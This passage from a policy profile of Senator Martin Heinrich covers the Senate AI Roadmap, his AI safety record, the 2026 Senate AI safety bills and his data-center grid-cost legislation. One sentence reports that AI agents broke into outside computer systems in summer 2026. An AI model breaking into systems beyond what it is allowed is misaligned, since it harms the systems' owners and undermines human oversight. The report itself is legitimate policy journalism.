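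The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, counted more than 80 recommendations in the Roadmap. SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024) described safety as a major focus, whereas IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found only "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Both descriptions are fair, because the Roadmap covers safety at length but contains very few rules. The senators cited four bills by number in the chapter on innovation, including two of Heinrich's own research proposals, but none in the chapter on safeguards.

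The forums' secrecy was easy to criticize. The senators defended the format as a way to get "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to each other. They published the participants' names and linked to written statements, but those statements don't show which arguments persuaded the senators or what companies said in the closed sessions.

Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the roadmap. The Chamber of Commerce wrote that many of the recommendations matched its own, and IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, praised the result, as Lawfare noted. This does not prove that companies wrote the policy, since universities and safety groups also wanted money for NIST and the NAIRR. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary, includes the separate complaint that existential risk got "relatively minor time" at the forums.

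The most serious criticism came from the Future of Life Institute, which argued that deferring to committees could hold up legislation "until it is too late for effective policy intervention". The senators had meant to "complement the traditional congressional committee-driven policy process", since AI does not fall under any single committee. That was reasonable, because a working group has no more power over bills than a caucus does, and committee members resent outsiders who write their laws. But deferring to committees does not explain why the four senators endorsed particular spending bills and no particular safety bill. A more likely reason is that they agreed on the spending and disagreed about the rules. *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, also describes a lack of consensus.

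Congress did little with the Roadmap. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive privacy law, requiring testing of frontier models or approving the $32 billion. A later law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, does fit the recommendations. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it.

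### What Heinrich has said about risk

Heinrich made his most technical statement about AI safety in 2021, when he and Portman asked the National Science Foundation to create research institutes devoted to safety and to ethics. In their letter, quoted by his office in *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*, they defined AI safety as technical work to make AI systems less dangerous. They wanted this research "pursued for [its] own ends", rather than as a set of good habits attached to other projects. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to how researchers describe alignment.

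They listed more ordinary harms: discrimination, loss of privacy, and systems that attackers can fool. They quoted the negotiators' statement on the 2021 defense law about preventing harmful AI, but left out its reference to uncontrollable AGI. The letter therefore supports research that could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it doesn't show that Heinrich was worried about that risk at the time.

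His later statements have a similar emphasis. On his Senate office's issue page, *Artificial Intelligence*, he names "real risks to our civil liberties, data privacy, intellectual property" and to Americans' right to be treated as individuals. He does not list catastrophic risk. The page still calls Schumer majority leader, so the text dates from before January 2025. The strongest language about doomsday and AGI under Heinrich's name is in the Roadmap, which he signed with three colleagues. That language shows what he was willing to endorse, which may be stronger or weaker than his own view.

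The bills he has backed also deal with harms that are already happening or easy to foresee. He has supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them without consent. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House let it lapse, and the Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

Heinrich and Rounds introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would have financial regulators set up programs in which banks and other firms could test AI products under supervision. A firm could ask for relief from a rule if it proposed another way to meet the rule's purpose. Regulators would learn how the products behave before they were widely used, but customers in a test could lose a protection if the substitute proved weaker. The Roadmap had proposed less, endorsing a study of gaps in financial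 regulation, which the same four senators had included in a 2023 bill.

This approach suits a lending model that discriminates, because a regulator can find the fault, compensate customers and change the rules. Bourgon and Bengio worried mainly about a failure that nobody could reverse. Preventing that kind of failure requires supervision before a system is built or released, by a regulator with the power to block it. None of Heinrich's bills described here would create that power for frontier models.

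### The Senate proposals of 2026

By September 2026 the Senate was again considering several requests that the Roadmap had left out. In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer and that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

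Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill that sources cited in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators had debated a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Bourgon had suggested a duty of care in 2023. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

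ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups feared that companies would end up setting their own standards. In an open letter, they asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that no committee vote was possible until after the November election. No public position by Heinrich on this bill is readily available.

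Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored a bill, S. 2938, to create a federal program for testing advanced AI. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. The program would be part of the Department of Energy, where Heinrich favors placing AI research, but it would make testing compulsory, which his own proposals do not. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

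Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went furthest, unveiling a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on September 23 to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Of these proposals, it is the closest to what Bourgon had requested. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that there was no timetable for a vote on it. Heinrich's view of the ban is also unknown. He has opposed a moratorium on data centers, but a senator could reasonably do so and still support banning superintelligence.

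Ben Ray Luján, New Mexico's other senator, has proposed a select committee on AI. It would address a problem the Roadmap described, that no single committee covers the technology, but it might also provoke opposition from committees that would lose jurisdiction. The proposal's latest status and Heinrich's position on it are unclear. In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties instead formed another caucus to write AI safety legislation, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026).

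## Electricity for data centers: who pays, and whether to pause building

Since becoming the senior Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Heinrich has increasingly dealt with AI's electricity use. He wants companies to keep building data centers but pay for the grid equipment the centers need. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a broad energy law that Heinrich had sponsored with three other senators. The version they introduced in September would have charged data centers for their use of power lines.

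Data centers use about 4.5 percent of American electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that their share could reach 15.3 percent by 2030, according to the *GRID Savings Act*, a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee fact sheet on one of Heinrich's bills. The 15.3 percent figure is the top of the laboratory's range. Utilities now expect demand to grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, up from the 24 gigawatts they forecast a few years ago. Their total may be too high because developers sometimes ask several utilities to connect the same project.

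### How one customer can raise everyone's bill

A utility that builds a power line or a substation normally recovers the cost over many years through the rates it charges. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* explains that large users have always paid for their electricity, but not necessarily for the new equipment they require.

Suppose a utility has to spend $100 million on the grid before it can connect a data center. If the utility spreads the cost over a million customers, each pays $100, plus interest. If it charges the data center, the customers pay nothing. Customers fare worst if the utility builds the upgrade and the data center never opens, because they pay for equipment that nobody needed.

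A data center can also lower other customers' electricity bills. Where the grid has spare capacity, the data center's payments help cover the cost of existing lines, so everyone else's share falls.

Costs can also cross state borders. PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, divides the cost of big regional transmission lines among its members. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, argued in a complaint to FERC that Marylanders were paying for regional lines that PJM needed mainly because of data centers concentrated elsewhere.

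### The letter to FERC and the June order

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC, which regulates interstate transmission, to write a rule that would let large loads connect to the grid faster. He argued that FERC already had authority over loads that connect directly to interstate lines. State regulators objected because states had traditionally handled those connections.

Heinrich and Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chairs the energy committee, then sent FERC's commissioners a joint letter, which E&E News' *Lee, Heinrich press FERC on data center grid connections* quotes. They supported FERC's effort to connect large loads and power plants faster. They also wrote that FERC "must ensure that residential customers are not forced to bear the costs", and asked it to respect the states' authority over retail sales and local permits. The letter was a rare agreement between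 the two senators, but they left FERC to decide where federal authority over a connection ends.

In June 2026 FERC unanimously declined to take over the process. It ordered each regional grid operator except the one in Texas to justify its rules for large loads or rewrite them. Latitude Media expected this approach to be faster than a national rule. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not find their own, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). Heinrich and senators from both parties called the order a good first step.

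Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not address who pays for upgrades to the shared network, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). David Lapp, who heads Maryland's consumer advocate office, thought the order had the same intent as his complaint, though it did not directly address the regional lines, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*.

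PJM proposed to cut power at times to large loads that had not brought matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). Congress could settle at least part of the jurisdictional question by law.

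### The GRID Savings Act

Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act (S. 5199) on August 3, 2026, which would give FERC clear authority over connecting large loads to interstate transmission. The *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers new or expanded sites with a peak demand of at least 150 megawatts. It counts demand before subtracting power made on site, so a company could not get under the threshold by building its own generators. The bill exempts the main Texas grid, which has more large loads waiting to connect than any other.

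The process would work as follows:

1. FERC would have a year to write national rules, with some requirements tailored to each region.
2. The company that runs the power lines would study each request and offer the customer a choice of connections, with estimated costs and schedules. One option would be a flexible connection with enforceable limits on operation.
3. The customer would pay the full cost of equipment that serves only its own site. It would also pay up front for upgrades to the shared network, but would get that money back as credits against its transmission charges.
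4. The customer would provide financial security, so that others would not have to cover the costs if the data center never opened.
5. The customer could volunteer to fund larger regional lines and receive a right to transmission service in return.

Heinrich argues that power plants have followed similar rules for two decades. A company whose demand requires costly new equipment "should pay for it", he said in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay for Grid* (2026).

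The credits make the bill weaker than that description implies. In the invented example, the company would bear the whole $100 million cost of a line that only the data center used. If the money went on the shared network instead, the company would in effect be lending it, because its later transmission charges would fall by $100 million. Other customers would not pay for an abandoned project, but they would lose payments that could have helped cover the cost of the rest of the grid. Credits are still reasonable where an upgrade also helps other users.

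The bill has two larger gaps. It keeps the usual division of costs for regional lines unless a company volunteers money, so it would not resolve Maryland's complaint. It also does not deal with the cost of power plants. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Ranking Member Heinrich and Energy Secretary Granholm Interview with Heatmap News* (2026), Heinrich warned that if gas plants supply most of the new demand, gas will cost more for the households and factories that already depend on it. Charging data centers for grid connections would not prevent that.

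The bill is easy to confuse with Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GRID Act. The GRID Act would make new data centers use power sources separate from the grid, according to a guide to bills in Congress by ACEG (2026), a group that campaigns for more transmission. This would protect other customers from connection costs more completely, but they would lose any benefit from sharing the grid with a large, paying user.

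### The pledge and the bill that Heinrich blocked

In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the generation and transmission that their data centers need. By September it had more than 300 signatories, including utilities and electric cooperatives. The White House presented the pledge as a way to build AI infrastructure quickly without burdening households. Heinrich objected that nobody could enforce it. "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," he told POLITICO, as Siegel (2026) reported in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

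The House tried to put the pledge into law with the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Quartz (2026) described the bill as an amendment to a 1978 law on utility regulation. Evans called it "common sense, bipartisan" and a response to his constituents' concerns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*.

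| | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would enforce it | Nobody | State regulators, if they adopt the standard | FERC |
| Size of user | Any company that signs | 100 megawatts or more | 150 megawatts or more |
| Costs | Generation and transmission | Generation, transmission and local distribution | Transmission |

The House bill covers more kinds of cost and applies to smaller users, but it only requires states to consider the standard. They would have to start within a year and finish within two, and could then reject it.

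The House passed the bill by a wide margin on September 16, 2026. The next day Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Heinrich objected. He argued that it was "not enough for us to tell states to consider" charging data centers and that Congress should pass a law "with real teeth", according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He also wanted Congress to do more about water use, clean energy and developers' dealings with local communities. He then asked the Senate to pass his own bill the same way, and Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected.

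Husted agreed that companies should pay. He wanted to act at once, arguing that communities would reject data centers if they expected higher bills, which would slow construction and help China. Moreno called Heinrich's move "Democrat obstruction". Husted was in a close race against the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and nearly every House Democrat had voted for the bill. Punchbowl News wrote that Democrats had to choose between looking bad and handing Husted a win (Goddard, 2026, *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*). Democrats denied that they had blocked the bill for political reasons. The election probably affected both sides' tactics, but Heinrich had made the same complaint about voluntary promises six weeks earlier.

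Supporters of the House bill can point to the 18 states that, by Latitude Media's count, have special rates for data centers in effect or approved, split evenly between Democratic and Republican governors. Half of these rates apply to users of 50 megawatts or less, far below Heinrich's threshold. State rates will probably remain the main way to turn companies' promises into enforceable commitments, according to ACEG's *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (2026). That weakens Heinrich's case against leaving the matter to states. The better argument for a federal rule is that Maryland's regulators cannot set rates for a data center in Virginia, even if Maryland customers help pay for its power lines.

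### Whether to pause building

Heinrich disagrees with some Democrats about whether to stop building data centers. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told POLITICO that he would consider a moratorium if Congress could not pass federal guardrails. Heinrich answered that a ban would only move data centers to wherever the rules were weakest, in a "race to the bottom", as Siegel reported. He expected developers to choose the communities least able to resist.

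This is a good argument against a ban in one county or state, because a developer can move to the next one. It is weaker against a national moratorium, because developers would have no other American community to move to. Some projects would go abroad, so an opponent of a national ban has to show that this would be worse than the harm at home. Pallone's position also has a tactical advantage, because companies that fear a ban have a stronger reason to accept binding rules, including the ones Heinrich wants. Heinrich has called for data centers to use the most water-efficient technology, be open about what they are asking for, and bring economic value to their communities.

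### Connecting new power plants faster

Building more data centers will require more electricity. On July 16, 2026, Heinrich introduced the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act to bring new supply onto the grid sooner. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation and Grid Initiative Aimed at Delivering Cheap, Reliable Power* (2026), more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage projects were waiting to connect, over twice the country's existing generating capacity. The average wait was more than five years, and the average connection cost had risen since 2017 from $225 to $422 per kilowatt, or from $22.5 million to $42.2 million for a 100-megawatt solar farm.

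Much of the delay comes from how grid operators study a new plant. They check whether the lines could carry its power in the worst hour of the year, such as a July evening when air conditioning use is high. If not, the developer may have to wait for upgrades, even though the lines have room for most of the year.

Heinrich's bill would make regional grid operators offer a fast track with a shorter study. In return, the plant's owner would agree to reduce output whenever the operator asked. Texas already uses a similar approach, known as "connect and manage". An analyst at the energy research group RMI credited it with helping Texas add more generation and demand than any other region.

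The owner would lose income when the lines were full, and grid operators could not always count on the plant when they needed it most. The fast track would therefore do more to add cheap energy over the year than to guarantee power at the peak, and many data centers need power day and night. Storage could reduce this problem. The bill's supporters include the solar industry's trade association, whose members would benefit.

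Heinrich also thinks AI can help solve the problem. He told Heatmap News that connection studies were "a perfect place" to use it, and recalled a FERC commissioner's example of an analysis that had taken more than 600 days and now took 10.

### The American Affordability and Jobs Act

Heinrich was negotiating a larger bill at the same time. In September 2026 he introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act with Lee and the two party leaders on the Senate's environment committee, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. ACEG lists Capito, a Republican, as the lead sponsor. The bill was mainly about faster permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Heinrich knew the subject from SunZia, a New Mexico power project he had supported through nearly two decades of permitting.

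The September version replaced a voluntary system with a requirement that data centers pay "all of their associated transmission costs", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper*. Utilities would charge data centers more for using the grid and use the extra money to reduce other customers' transmission charges. This went further than the GRID Savings Act, which deals mostly with the cost of connecting to the grid. States could adopt further protections, which the bill called a "Ratepayer Protection Floor".

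*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under these provisions, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work. The estimate predates the Senate's November amendments, so it applies to the sponsors' plan but not necessarily to the final law.

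The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to move ahead with the bill, according to Duyshart and Nober's *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*, and passed it later that month. The House approved it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The bill would have failed if those 46 had voted against it. Trump signed it on December 3 as H.R. 2347, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

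House Democratic leaders opposed the bill, arguing that it gutted the country's main environmental review law, weakened tribal sovereignty and eliminated judicial review. They also saw no guarantee that the Trump administration would approve low-carbon projects. Heinrich maintained that the September version protected environmental review and historic preservation, and he expected more transmission to bring cheaper and cleaner power. That outcome depends partly on the administration, which he had accused in July of poisoning the negotiations by obstructing wind power.

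The law also makes his September objection easier to defend. Blocking Husted's bill meant Congress did nothing about data centers before the election, but eleven weeks later Heinrich had a much broader energy law. FERC now has to decide which of its new tasks to do first, as McCarthy (2026) wrote in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*.

### The committee in 2027

Heinrich said in August that the GRID Savings Act would be a top priority if he became chair of the energy committee in January 2027. Becoming chair depended on Democrats winning control of the Senate in November 2026. The Senate formally fills its committee posts only when the new Congress meets, so his chairmanship was still unconfirmed in early December.

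A chair decides which bills get hearings and votes, and would lead the committee's oversight of how FERC carries out the new law. The committee also oversees the Energy Department, including the AI research that Heinrich tried to expand in 2019, and would oversee the mandatory model tests that Hawley and Blumenthal want the department to run.
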